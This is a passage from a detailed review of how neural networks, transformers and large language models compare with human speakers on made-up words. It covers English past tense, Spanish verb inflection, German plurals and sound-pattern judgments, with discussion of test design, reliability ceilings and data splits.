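So English speakers could have learned the preference. But Daland and colleagues' result doesn't prove that they did, and the sound properties themselves may be innate. Berent's case for a universal principle also draws on results from speakers of other languages, which a model of English does not explain. *An Evaluation of Universal Grammar and the Phonological Mind*, a critique of Berent's claims, objects to the idea of a universal that languages can violate, as English does in words like "stop", where the "s" has more sonority than the "t" after it.

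Newer experiments suggest that sonority has at most a weak influence on how people process clusters they already know. *Frequency of use and sonority sequencing in first- and second-language consonant cluster perception* (2025) reports that listeners made fewer errors on clusters that violated the sonority principle than on those that obeyed it. The paper attributes this surprising result to some other difference between the clusters, but sonority clearly did not help. Polish listeners in *The Role of Phonological Factors in the Processing of Polish Phonotactics* (2025) took longer to judge made-up words whose final cluster obeyed the principle but did not exist in Polish. They were quicker when the cluster violated the principle, whether or not it existed in Polish. Words with onsets missing from a network's training data are therefore the informative test, and a network can fail on them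 even when its overall correlation is good.

### Networks trained on phonemes

A neural network can score a word by predicting its sounds one at a time. After "b", it gives each possible next phoneme a probability, then does the same after "bl", and so on. The word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its sounds. "Bnick" should get a low probability because "n" is very unlikely after an initial "b".

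A recurrent network carries a summary of all earlier sounds forward, so it could in principle learn restrictions that Hayes and Wilson's basic program could not find. One example is vowel harmony in the verbs of Shona, a language of Zimbabwe. The program ran for several days and found 300 constraints. These handled vowels separated by one consonant but completely missed the pattern in vowels separated by two, because there were 1.9 billion constraints of the necessary length to search. Hayes and Wilson solved this by also giving the program each word's vowels as a separate string. A recurrent network doesn't need that string, but it still has to learn which earlier sounds matter.

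*Using LSTMs to Assess the Obligatoriness of Phonological Distinctive Features for Phonotactic Learning* (Mirea and Bicknell, 2019) compares two recurrent networks trained on English words. One started with the properties of each sound, while the other treated phonemes as arbitrary symbols. Both networks' predictions correlated with people's judgments of made-up words, and the one without sound properties better predicted real words it had not seen. Mirea and Bicknell concluded that a learner does not need to start with sound properties.

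Mirea and Bicknell's original data contained repeated words, so some words were in both the training and test sets. In an erratum, they repeated the work with 38,882 unique words and no overlap, which changed the numbers but not their argument.

This need not contradict Daland and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A network can predict unseen real words well if it has learned how common different sequences are in English. None of those words begins with "bn" or "lb", so a network could score very well without any sensible preference between the two. It might still learn one by treating "n", "l" and "r" alike because they occur in similar positions, but only tests on made-up words with such onsets can show whether it has.

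The choice of test words also matters for recent, larger models trained on about as much language as a child hears. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling at BabyLM Scale* (2026) uses models that take phonemes as input instead of letters. Researchers often test such models on pairs of a real word and a made-up one, counting how often the model gives the real word the higher probability. The paper found that in 70.3% of the pairs in one widely used test set, the real word also had more typical sequences of three sounds. A model that had learned only those sequences, and no whole words, could therefore score about 70%. The paper redesigns the test to separate recognising a word from recognising typical sound patterns. Conversely, a network that has memorised its training words may distinguish "brick" from "bnick" without having learned whether "blick" sounds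 possible.

### Large language models and made-up words

Large language models process text in chunks called tokens, which may contain several letters and often cut across the parts of a made-up word. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o splits the made-up Italian word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian ending, but splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". A model that processes such fragments may miss patterns that are obvious to a person.

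Chen and colleagues tested five models on what made-up words seem to mean. This is a different question from whether the words sound possible, but both depend on the word's form. In the first experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) and chose which of two made-up words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. In the second, another 60 matched a made-up word to one of two real words. The table shows how often each model's choice matched an individual person's, with the range over two versions of the instructions.

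| Model | Two made-up options (%) | Two real options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50–54 | 56–60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52–54 | 56–59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49–53 | 56–58 |
| o4-mini | 54–56 | 58–59 |
| Minerva-7B | 55–59 | 44–51 |
| fastText | 66 | 58 |

FastText is a much simpler program that represents a word by the short strings of letters in it. In the first experiment, it agreed with people's choices 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is close to the limit, because people disagreed with each other and even a model that always made the majority choice would have agreed with individuals at most about 71% of the time.

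In that experiment, only Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, did better than chance, and only with one version of the instructions. The result was no longer significant when Chen and colleagues used only the items that every model had answered. With the plain instructions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing between two answers. Telling it to answer as a young native speaker raised this to 60%, but across all five models that instruction did not bring the answers closer to people's.

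The comparison favors fastText, because the experimenters used it to choose which words counted as related. But that can't explain why most of the language models were near chance. They did better when the options were real words, which suggests that they rely more on known words than on the made-up word's form. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Language models can also be used to invent words. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, built a system in which a model writes a program that generates words with the sounds of a chosen language, then examines the output and revises the program. One Welsh-like result was "rékólh", whose last two letters stand for a sound typical of Welsh. A convincing list of words shows that the model can describe the usual patterns of Welsh, which its training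 data probably covered in some detail, but not that it would rank unfamiliar words as Welsh speakers do. A program can exclude both "bn" and "lb" without ranking one above the other.

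## Collecting people's answers and scoring a network against them

Researchers usually measure how closely a network matches people by correlating their answers across a set of made-up words. The correlation partly depends on choices unrelated to how similar the two are, such as how many people the experimenters tested, which words the network trained on, and even which random numbers set its starting weights. The English past tense is a good example because several groups since 2018 have compared different networks with the same human answers, which Albright and Hayes published in 2003.

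### Prompts, speakers and answers

Experimenters can present made-up words in writing or in speech. Written prompts make clear which word is meant, but the spelling can suggest a related word. Spoken prompts avoid the spelling problem and work with people who read little, although listeners sometimes mishear. In *Literacy-related differences in morphological knowledge*, Dąbrowska, Pascual and colleagues (2023) used spoken prompts with 47 Spanish-speaking women, mostly in their sixties and seventies. Fourteen had learned to read as children, 13 had learned late in life, and 20 were still learning.

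The experimenter presented 24 made-up verbs as words from Lepe, a Spanish village. She gave each verb a meaning, because people with little schooling sometimes refuse to inflect a word they don't understand. "Tarrer", for instance, meant to cover something with a cloth. Each woman heard that "we" always used to do this ("tarríamos") and had to say that Diego did too. The expected answer was "tarría", but at most seven of the 47 women gave it. The group gave 23 different answers for this verb and from 11 to 33 for each of the others.

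Researchers have to decide which of these answers count as the same, and they have to code the network's answers by the same rule. "Terría" has the right ending on an altered stem, "tarraba" has the ending of another class of verbs, and "tarrió" is a different past tense. Dąbrowska and colleagues rejected the last two but accepted "terría", because they were interested in endings and some of the women may have been hard of hearing. The women still learning to read kept the stem intact in only 60% of their answers, compared with 95% for those who had learned as children, so requiring the exact stem would have lowered the first group's scores far more.

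Individual scores ranged from 0 to 21 out of 24. The women who had learned to read as children averaged 50%, the late learners 32% and those still learning 21%. University students would probably vary less, but most of the women in the top group had degrees, and that group still missed half the answers on average. In an earlier experiment that Dąbrowska and colleagues cite, Spanish-speaking adults gave the right form of real verbs 98% of the time and of made-up ones 66%. When people differ as much as these women did, a group average may not describe any actual speaker, so it helps to keep each person's answers separate.

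Experimenters can also choose whether people produce a form or rate forms supplied to them. Producing a form is closer to ordinary speech and to what a sequence-to-sequence model does, but it gives little information about uncommon forms. Albright and Hayes had about 24 people produce a past tense for each verb. If 3% of speakers would use a form, there is a 48% chance that none of those 24 will. Ratings can distinguish that form from one that nobody would use, although people sometimes give decent ratings to forms they would never say.

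### The highest correlation a perfect model could reach

Even a perfect model of English speakers would not correlate at 1 with the answers of 24 of them, because another 24 would have answered a little differently. The model's own scores can also vary by chance. Statisticians measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between the words. Chance variation widens the spread of both sets of scores without making them rise and fall together, so it pulls the correlation towards zero:

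observed correlation = true correlation × √(people's reliability × network's reliability)

For a perfect model the true correlation is 1, so the square root is the ceiling.

Suppose the share of all speakers who would choose "-ed" averages 80% across verbs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The real variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. Testing 24 people per verb adds a chance variance of about 0.0057, so people's reliability is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0057), or about 0.80. Suppose also that two copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, give probabilities that correlate at 0.50 across the verbs. The reliability of one copy is then 0.50, and the ceiling is √(0.80 × 0.50), or 0.63. A network that scored 0.50 would have reached 79% of the ceiling.

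Testing 100 people per verb would raise people's reliability to 0.94 and the ceiling to 0.69. Averaging ten copies of the network does more. If one copy has reliability r, the average of n copies has

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

which comes to 0.91 for ten copies here and lifts the ceiling to 0.85, even with the original 24 people. Training nine more small networks is also much cheaper than recruiting speakers. The same formula gives people's reliability from real data: split the speakers into two halves, correlate the halves across the words, and set n to 2. The calculation assumes that the chance errors on the two sides are unrelated, and it is only approximate for rank correlations.

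### What the network trains on

Before comparing a network with people, researchers check that it has learned the language by testing it on real words left out of its training. A network that trained on "pongo", a form of the Spanish verb "poner", can produce another form, "ponga", by changing one letter, even though nothing about "poner" predicts the "g". To prevent this, researchers can hold out whole lemmas, meaning dictionary words together with all their forms, so that no word has forms in both the training and test sets.

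Researchers have disagreed about how much shared lemmas inflate accuracy, and one much-discussed estimate is 30%. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, tested four systems on six languages and found that accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between words whose lemmas had and had not appeared in training. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, split the data in a new way and found an average drop of 11%. They traced part of the earlier 30% estimate to its splits, which had also cut the number of lemmas in the training data by almost 30%. Holding out lemmas is therefore worth doing, but two splits can be compared fairly only if their training sets contain the same number of lemmas.

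The kind of form had a much larger effect in the 2023 tests. Accuracy was 48 to 50 points lower for combinations of features, such as person and tense, that had not appeared in training with any word. The gap was large even in Turkish and Swahili, where each part of the ending has its own meaning and a learner should be able to work out a new combination. This doesn't matter for the English past tense, which is a single form, but it would for a test like the Spanish one. People also have trouble with rare forms. The women who were still learning to read got none of the "you all" forms right in one of the two past tenses. Accuracy also varied with how the data was split. The best and worst of five random splits of the same data differed by 4 to 13 points on average, depending on how the researchers drew the samples.

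Researchers must also decide how often each word appears in the network's training data. They can train on types, with every verb appearing equally often, or on tokens, with "went" appearing far more often than "googled". In one English data set, irregular verbs make up about 4% of the types but 31% of the tokens. Most of the past-tense studies train on types, because experiments suggest that people ignore token frequency when they extend a pattern. Corkery and colleagues also tried training on tokens, which fit people's answers less well. When they used the logarithm of token frequency instead, the fit was about the same as with types.

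### Kirov and Cotterell's network

In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell used a design developed for machine translation. One recurrent network processes the verb's phonemes in order, and a second produces the past tense one phoneme at a time. A mechanism called attention lets the second network use information from any part of the verb at each step.

They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and trained the network on 80% of them for 100 passes. The network gave the right past tense for 98.9% of the regular verbs it had not seen. A few of the errors had odd vowels, such as "thun" for "thin", but none were like "membled". It also got 28.6% of the unseen irregular verbs right, or five verbs. Three of those were "retold", "partook" and "withdrew", whose simple forms "told", "took" and "drew" had been in the training data, so holding out lemmas does not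 stop a network from using close relatives of the test word.

Kirov and Cotterell also answer Pinker and Prince's objection that a model of the past tense can't apply what it learns to other endings. They trained one network on four forms of each verb at once, including the "-s" form, with a marker in the input for the form they wanted. It learned the past tense in fewer passes through the training data than the network trained only on past tenses, presumably because "-s" and "-ed" follow the same voicing pattern. Pinker and Prince's objections about "ring" and "wring", and about patterns found in no human language, still apply.

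The table gives the rank correlations of the network and the rule learner with what people produced for the made-up verbs. Each of the 58 verbs had one regular form and one irregular form, except for 16 that had two irregular forms, which makes 74 irregular forms in total.

| Forms | Network | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|
| regular (58) | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| irregular (74) | 0.45 | 0.36 |

On these figures the network did slightly better than Albright and Hayes's rule learner. But with only 58 verbs, the 95% confidence interval around the network's correlation of 0.48 runs from about 0.25 to 0.66, which includes the rule learner's 0.35. The network's figures also came from one training run. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Slaapte or Sliep?*, later replicated the English findings and extended the simulations to Dutch and German.

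### The same network, trained again

Corkery and colleagues trained the same design 20 times, ten times on Kirov and Cotterell's verbs and ten times on Albright and Hayes's slightly larger set. The ten networks trained on each set differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The researchers used every real verb for training, reasoning that adults know them all.

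All 20 networks learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people's answers on the made-up verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were at the high end of what this design produces. The networks nearly always agreed on the most likely past tense of a verb, usually the regular one, but seldom on the second most likely.

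It may be wrong to compare a single network with an average over 24 people, so Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks, treated each as one participant, and sampled 100 answers per verb from each. The table shows how the networks' answers correlate with the forms people produced and with their ratings of the forms. Rank correlations use only the order of the verbs, while linear correlations also use the size of the differences between them.

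| Measure | Rule learner | Single network (average of 10) | 50 networks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced, regular, rank | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Produced, irregular, rank | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Produced, regular, linear | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Produced, irregular, linear | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Rated, regular, rank | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Rated, irregular, rank | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Rated, regular, linear | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
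| Rated, irregular, linear | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The rule learner leads on six of the eight measures, but it has one advantage over a single network. It gives the same scores every time, so chance variation doesn't weaken its results. Pooling networks removes most of that advantage. For the regular forms that people produced, pooling raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.45, about what the reliability formula predicts if one network has a reliability of 0.5. For irregular forms, the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.19. (The paper's text gives 0.22 for single networks, but that is lower than any of the individual results.) If chance differences between networks were hiding a good match, pooling should have raised this correlation too, so the poor fit on irregular forms seems to be real.

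Like people, the pooled networks gave more irregular answers for verbs that resemble many real irregular ones, and nearly all their answers were plausible. But the networks preferred an irregular form for four verbs, while people did so only for "chind", which they left unchanged in the past tense. The networks favored "chound" for that verb.

Treating random seeds as participants is also questionable. The 50 networks had identical vocabularies and differed only by chance, whereas the Spanish women differed in schooling and in how much they had read. Giving each network its own sample of the language would match the human group more closely. That might change the spread of answers, but it isn't clear whether it would improve the fit for individual verbs.

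### Why one answer gets nearly all the probability

For "nold", one of the networks gave "nolded" a probability of 0.987 and the runner-up, "nelt", 0.012. The top answer got more than 0.98 for the great majority of verbs, whereas people rarely agree so strongly on one answer.

Training makes the network nearly certain about the past tenses of real verbs, and it then gives made-up verbs similarly extreme probabilities. Nearly every verb in the training data has one correct past tense, and training reduces a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct form. The penalty is 0.22 when p is 0.80 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so more training keeps pushing p towards 1. If a verb appeared with "-ed" in 80% of its examples and with an irregular form in the other 20%, the average penalty would be lowest at probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. But few English verbs vary like that,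 and the network has enough weights to learn each verb separately.

This also helps to explain why the results depend so much on the seed. When most regular forms have probabilities between 0.98 and 1, a change in the third decimal place can move a verb a long way up or down the ranking. Rescaling the probabilities, as Hayes and Wilson did for wordlikeness, would not help, because it leaves the verbs in much the same order. Training the network directly on the spread of people's answers would surely improve the match, but Corkery and colleagues reject that as a model of human learning because people hear only the correct forms.

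They tried stopping the training early instead. After ten passes, the average probability of the top answer was 0.92, compared with 0.97 after 100, and the correlations with people were the highest of the run, at 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones. But the networks got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right, whereas adults know forms such as "went". The same weights have to store the exceptions and handle new verbs, and in this design getting better at the exceptions made the network worse at new verbs. A separate memory for exceptions, as Pinker and Prince proposed, would be one solution. A different architecture, or training that penalises excessive certainty, might be another.

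As with the learners' settings in the Hungarian study, researchers should not choose the number of passes using the answers they will score the network against. They could use held-out real verbs instead.

### Transformers on the same verbs

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can relate any two sounds in a word directly. Two studies from 2022 tested transformers on Albright and Hayes's verbs. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann compared a transformer with four recurrent designs, which varied in whether they used attention and whether they read the verb in one direction or both. They trained each design with ten random seeds and averaged the probabilities. The table gives each design's accuracy on unseen regular verbs and its rank correlations with people's answers.

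| Model | Accuracy (%) | Produced, regular | Produced, irregular | Rated, regular | Rated, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 99.7 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Both directions, attention | 97.5 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Both directions, no attention | 82.7 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| One direction, attention | 96.5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| One direction, no attention | 77.7 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
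| Transformer | 99.2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The transformer fits people's answers best on all four measures, and it is the only network here that beats the rule learner on ratings of regular forms. But its lead over the rule learner is small, given that the test has only 58 verbs. The first recurrent design in the table is the one Kirov and Cotterell used. Its score of 0.28 for the regular forms people produced is well below the 0.48 they reported.

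Accuracy was a poor guide to how closely a network resembled people. The one-directional network without attention got more than a fifth of the unseen regular verbs wrong, yet it matched people's irregular answers about as well as any other recurrent design. Across all five designs and both languages, English and German, the correlation between accuracy and fit to people's ratings was −0.17, too small to distinguish from zero.

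Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, varied the training instead of the architecture. They trained transformers on types or tokens, with or without labels marking each verb as regular or irregular, and with or without a mechanism for copying sounds from the input. Some versions also changed the proportion of irregular verbs in each training pass. They trained each of the 56 combinations with five seeds. The linear correlation with the regular forms people produced ranged from −0.19 to 0.70 and averaged 0.31.

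One of the two versions that Ma and Gao singled out as fitting people best was trained on equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs in every pass. For regular forms, it correlated at 0.62 with what people produced and 0.74 with their ratings. For irregular forms, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.45. However, it got only 73% of unseen real regular verbs right, the same trade-off that Corkery and colleagues found with early stopping in a different architecture. The high correlations also overstate its fit to people, because a version chosen from 56 for matching the human answers will match them partly by luck.

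Ma and Gao's transformers were more all-or-nothing than people. Speakers produced at least one irregular answer for every verb except "nace", but the version with balanced training gave only regular forms for 36 of the 58 verbs. Ma and Gao concluded that their transformers do not fit human data well. Wiemerslage and colleagues had more favorable results, but they also doubted that any of their networks closely resembled people, mainly because of the results for German plurals.

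Shared tasks make it harder to choose a model by its test score, because the organisers fix the test items and withhold the answers. SIGMORPHON, a group that runs competitions for programs that inflect words, held a shared task in 2021 in which entrants predicted speakers' judgments of made-up words. It set a similar task for Korean in 2023.

### How the networks learn over time

Unlike Rumelhart and McClelland, Kirov and Cotterell kept the training data constant, and they looked at how the answers changed from one pass through the data to the next. Individual irregular verbs went back and forth between right and wrong. The network produced "clinged" after five passes, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14, and settled on "clung" only after several more changes. Children's irregular verbs waver in a similar way. But the irregular verbs did not start out right and then go wrong as a group,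 as the 1986 account of children's learning would require. Kirov and Cotterell were careful not to present the network as a model of a child, but suggested it could still be useful if it ends up matching what an adult knows.

*Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection* (2025) argues that networks have become far more accurate since the 1980s but still differ from children in three ways: they generalise poorly when trained on only a few forms of each word, they apply irregular patterns too freely, and their errors do not change over time as children's do. Because these problems have persisted through several generations of networks, the paper calls them "innate" to networks as a class.

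The amount of data is part of the first problem. Payne and Kodner, in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, put a child's input at 500 to 1,000 different words, while Kirov and Cotterell's network learned from about 3,500 verbs. A child also hears only a few forms of each word. In millions of words of speech to Spanish-speaking children, the typical verb appears in two of its roughly three dozen forms. These figures weaken the case for the networks as models of children, but much less so as models of adults, who know thousands of verbs.

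Children often say "comed" and almost never make the opposite error, such as "pang" for "pinged". Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, looked for the same imbalance in networks. A transformer's most common errors were forms like "pang" and other unnatural forms. Another network made more errors like "comed" than like "pang", but not ten times more, as children do. The error rate of a variant of that network just went up and down, with no period of getting worse before getting better. In *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models* (2025), the same group blames much of the disagreement about networks on inconsistent training and testing, and recommends comparing networks with children's development as well as measuring accuracy.

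The third difference may not hold for all networks. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) studied a simplified task with one dominant pattern and some systematic exceptions. Networks partly learned the exceptions, then slipped back towards the dominant pattern, and finally recovered. A network can therefore go through something like a child's "came", "comed", "came" without being a model of language, so finding that sequence in a past-tense network would be weak evidence that it learns as children do.

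## Testing patterns that only some words follow

The English past tense is an easy test because "-ed" is both the most common ending and the one people give to most made-up verbs. A network that matches people's answers in English may therefore have learned when speakers extend a pattern, or only which pattern is most common.

German plurals and Spanish verbs are harder tests. In most counts, no plural ending covers a clear majority of German nouns, and one of the rarest endings appears on many kinds of new words. In Spanish, about 7% of verbs share an irregular pattern that speakers use correctly in real verbs but seldom extend to invented ones.

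### Five German plurals

German nouns form the plural with one of four suffixes or no suffix. The table shows each ending's type and token frequency, as quoted by McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) in *Inflecting when there's no majority*.

| Ending | Example | Share of different nouns (%) | Share of occurrences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | Strasse, Strassen (street) | 48 | 45 |
| -e | Hund, Hunde (dog) | 27 | 21 |
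| none | Daumen, Daumen (thumb) | 17 | 29 |
| -er | Kind, Kinder (child) | 4 | 3 |
| -s | Auto, Autos (car) | 4 | 2 |

Some of these plurals also have the vowel change described earlier, as in "Wald" and "Wälder" (forest). How common each ending is depends on the word list. Counts for "-s" range from 2.6% of nouns, a figure cited in *Modeling Morphology With Linear Discriminative Learning* (Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen, 2021), to 7.2%, from Clahsen, Wiese and colleagues. Grammatical gender is a strong clue to the plural ending. Most feminine nouns take "-(e)n", while nouns that take "-e" are often masculine or neuter.

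In 1995, Gary Marcus and colleagues, including Steven Pinker, argued that "-s" is the default plural ending in German, the counterpart of "-ed" in the rules-plus-memory account. The plural of "Bader" (barber) is also "Bader", but a family with that surname are "die Baders". Shortened words, acronyms and recent borrowings also tend to take "-s". They reasoned that a network extends a pattern either because it is frequent or because a new word resembles known words that follow it. Since "-s" is rare and the nouns that take it don't sound alike, a network should have trouble extending it.

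In 1999, Peter Indefrey disputed the claim that German has only one default plural ending. He pointed out that "-e" and "-(e)n" replace "-s" where "-s" would be hard to pronounce, as in the plural of the letter X. He considered both replacements regular, with the noun's gender determining which is used.

Marcus and colleagues tested their claim with 24 made-up nouns of one syllable. Twelve rhymed with real nouns, such as "Pind", which rhymes with "Kind". The other twelve, such as "Fnöhk" and "Plaupf", rhymed with nothing and sounded odd. If speakers use "-s" when no known word can guide them, it should get higher ratings on the non-rhymes. Forty-eight people rated the possible plurals in sentences, from 1 (perfectly unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). The average rating for "-s" rose from 3.5 on rhymes to 3.8 on non-rhymes, while "-e" fell from 3.8 to 3.4 and "-(e)n" from 2.6 to 2.4. The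 "-s" ending was rated highest for seven of the twelve non-rhymes but only two of the rhymes.

### What German speakers produce

People use "-s" much less when they have to supply the plural themselves. In *No default plural marker in Modern High German*, Zaretsky, Müller and Lange (2016) gave the same 24 nouns to 585 adults, who wrote down the first plural that came to mind. On the non-rhymes, 54% of the plurals had "-e" (with or without a vowel change), 28% had "-(e)n", 16% had "-s" and 3% had "-er". On the rhymes, 60% had "-e", 20% had "-(e)n", 8% had "-s" and 12% had "-er".

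The share of "-s" doubles on the odd-sounding nouns, as Marcus and colleagues would expect, but "-(e)n" gains just as many percentage points. The choice of test words may explain part of both increases. In Zaretsky and colleagues' list of the real nouns that the rhymes most resemble, nearly all take "-e" or "-er", only one takes "-(e)n", and none takes "-s". Someone who copied "Kinder" to get "Pinder" has no similar real word to copy for "Fnöhk", so the other endings were bound to gain.

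In a further analysis that took several properties of the nouns into account, whether a noun rhymed no longer had a significant effect on any ending. But the analysis could hardly separate rhyming from another of those properties, the plural of the most similar real noun, which was "none" for every non-rhyme. The percentages still show that "-s" is not the ending most people use by default for a strange noun, at least in writing and without a sentence around it.

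McCurdy and colleagues repeated the test online with 150 speakers, partly because they needed individual answers to compare with a network. They presented every noun as neuter, with the article "das". The speakers again used "-e" most often, followed by "-(e)n". They used "-s" for 4% of rhymes and 6% of non-rhymes.

The same 150 people then rated all the possible plurals. They had produced "-e" most often, but they gave "-(e)n" the highest average rating. In a third of cases, they rated some other form above the one they had written. The task alone can therefore change which ending ranks first, so a network that produces plurals should be compared with the plurals people produce.

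The change of task doesn't explain the high ratings for "-s" in 1995, since the 150 speakers gave it an average rating of only 2.5 on non-rhymes. McCurdy and colleagues suspect that the sentences used in 1995 raised the ratings. Some used the made-up noun as a surname, and German surnames must take "-s", so these sentences may have made "-s" seem more acceptable everywhere.

### Gender matters less to people than to a network

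Marcus and colleagues reported no effect of gender, but Zaretsky and colleagues found one. McCurdy, Lopez and Goldwater (2020), in *Conditioning, but on which distribution?*, report that speakers in the large study used "-(e)n" for 33% of these nouns when they were feminine and 19% when they were not. In their own experiment, 92 speakers each saw eight nouns of each gender, and the figures were 33% and 26%.

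These differences are small compared with those in the real vocabulary, where rhyming nouns often have different plurals depending on their gender. For example, the feminine "Wahl" (vote) has the plural "Wahlen", and the neuter "Mal" (time) has "Male". McCurdy and colleagues gave a sequence-to-sequence network the same made-up nouns in all three genders, and its answers depended on gender far more than people's did.

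They also compared the answers with each ending's share of all German nouns and its share of nouns of the same gender. People's answers correlated at 0.67 with the overall shares and 0.49 with the shares by gender, while the network's correlated at 0.41 and 0.62. So people did roughly match frequencies, but over a broader set of nouns than the network did.

One possible reason is that the test nouns all have one syllable and end in a consonant, and few real nouns of that shape are feminine. Speakers may rely mainly on this shape, since their answers correlated most strongly, at 0.78, with how common each plural is overall among nouns of that shape. Removing gender from the network's input might make its answers for made-up nouns more like people's, but it would then get more real nouns wrong. Adults can ignore the gender of a made-up noun without this problem because they already know the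 plurals of real nouns.

### The most popular answer and the spread

To test Marcus's prediction about networks, McCurdy and colleagues used the network design that Kirov and Cotterell had applied to English. They trained 25 copies of the network on German nouns marked for gender, which got 88.8% of unseen real nouns right. They then pooled the copies' top answers for the 24 made-up nouns. The table compares these with the 150 speakers' answers.

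| Ending | People, rhymes (%) | Network, rhymes (%) | People, non-rhymes (%) | Network, non-rhymes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45 | 68 | 45 | 92 |
| -(e)n | 25 | 6 | 35 | 3 |
| -er | 17 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| -s | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| none | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| other | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The network identified "-e" as the most popular ending for both groups of nouns. It had also learned something about context, because "-e" is the most common ending in its data for neuter nouns (52%) and one-syllable nouns (67%), but not overall. However, "-e" made up about 80% of the network's answers, compared with 45% of people's. On the odd-sounding nouns, people used "-(e)n" and "-s" more often, while the network used both less often and gave "-e" more than 90% of the time.

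One way to measure how closely the network matches people is to take the smaller of their two percentages for each ending and add these up. A perfect match gives 100%. By this measure, people and the network overlap by 73% on rhymes and 53% on non-rhymes. A program that always answered "-e" would score 45% on both, so the network did only slightly better than that on non-rhymes.

A program could also ignore the noun and pick endings at random, in proportion to their share of the nouns in the network's data set. It would choose "-(e)n" most often, which is not people's favorite, but its answers on the non-rhymes would still overlap with theirs by 81%. The network does choose people's favorite most often, but it gets the spread of answers across the endings wrong. McCurdy and colleagues also checked, for each ending, whether the network used it more for the same nouns as people did, and found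 no significant correlation.

The network predicted the correct ending for 85% of unseen real nouns that take "-er" but only 56% of those that take "-s". The two endings are similarly rare, so rarity alone doesn't explain the network's poorer results on "-s". This fits Marcus's argument that a network will do poorly on a class of words that have no common sound.

Part of the gap in spread may come from the scoring, which counted only the top answer from each of the 25 copies. If every copy gave "-e" a probability of 0.6 and "-(e)n" 0.4, the pooled result would be 100% "-e". *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* reports that for the networks it tested on the same nouns, the average probability of "-e" was much lower than its share of the top answers. But a network's lower-ranked answers can be poor estimates of people's second choices. For "Spert",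 one of McCurdy's copies ranked "Sperte" first, followed by "Spelte", "Spente", "Sperten" and "Fspern".

### Transformers, and a shortcut through word length

A transformer's answers were closer to people's. In *A Comprehensive Comparison*, its second most frequent ending was "-(e)n", as it is for people, and it gave "-s" a higher average probability on non-rhymes than on rhymes. Its probabilities for "-s" had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings and 0.50 with how often they produced the ending. For "-e", "-(e)n" and "-er", the correlations with production were only 0.11 to 0.30, and with 24 nouns a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be chance. *A Comprehensive Comparison* still counts the transformer's German answers as unlike people's, because the transformer overused "-e" too. *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021), which trained a transformer and a recurrent network on 4,000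 German nouns, found that both had trouble extending the rarer endings.

A network can also use "-s" more often on odd nouns for the wrong reason. Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, studied a recurrent network that read each noun in one direction and had no attention mechanism. It gave "-s" more often to non-rhymes than to rhymes, though the difference was not statistically significant. They found that the network relied on a noun's gender and last letters, as rule-based models of German do, but also on the noun's length.

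In German, a noun's length helps predict whether it takes "-s". In McCurdy's data, 12.5% of one-syllable nouns take "-s", compared with 4% of all nouns. But Marcus's non-rhymes average 5.1 letters and the rhymes 4.1, so a network can treat the two groups differently based on length alone, even if it doesn't detect that the non-rhymes sound strange. Using rhymes and non-rhymes of equal length would remove the problem.

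### Models with a default rule, and a model with meanings

In *Where Defaults Don't Help*, Nakisa and Hahn tested whether German has a default plural by checking whether adding one to a model improved its predictions for real nouns. A small network predicted the plural class of 83.5% of unseen nouns, the Generalized Context Model 75%, and a program that copied the most similar noun 71%. All three did better than a hybrid that combined a network with a default rule for "-s". Nakisa and Hahn later collected people's plurals for Marcus's made-up nouns, and the Generalized Context Model matched those better without a rule for "-s" than with one.

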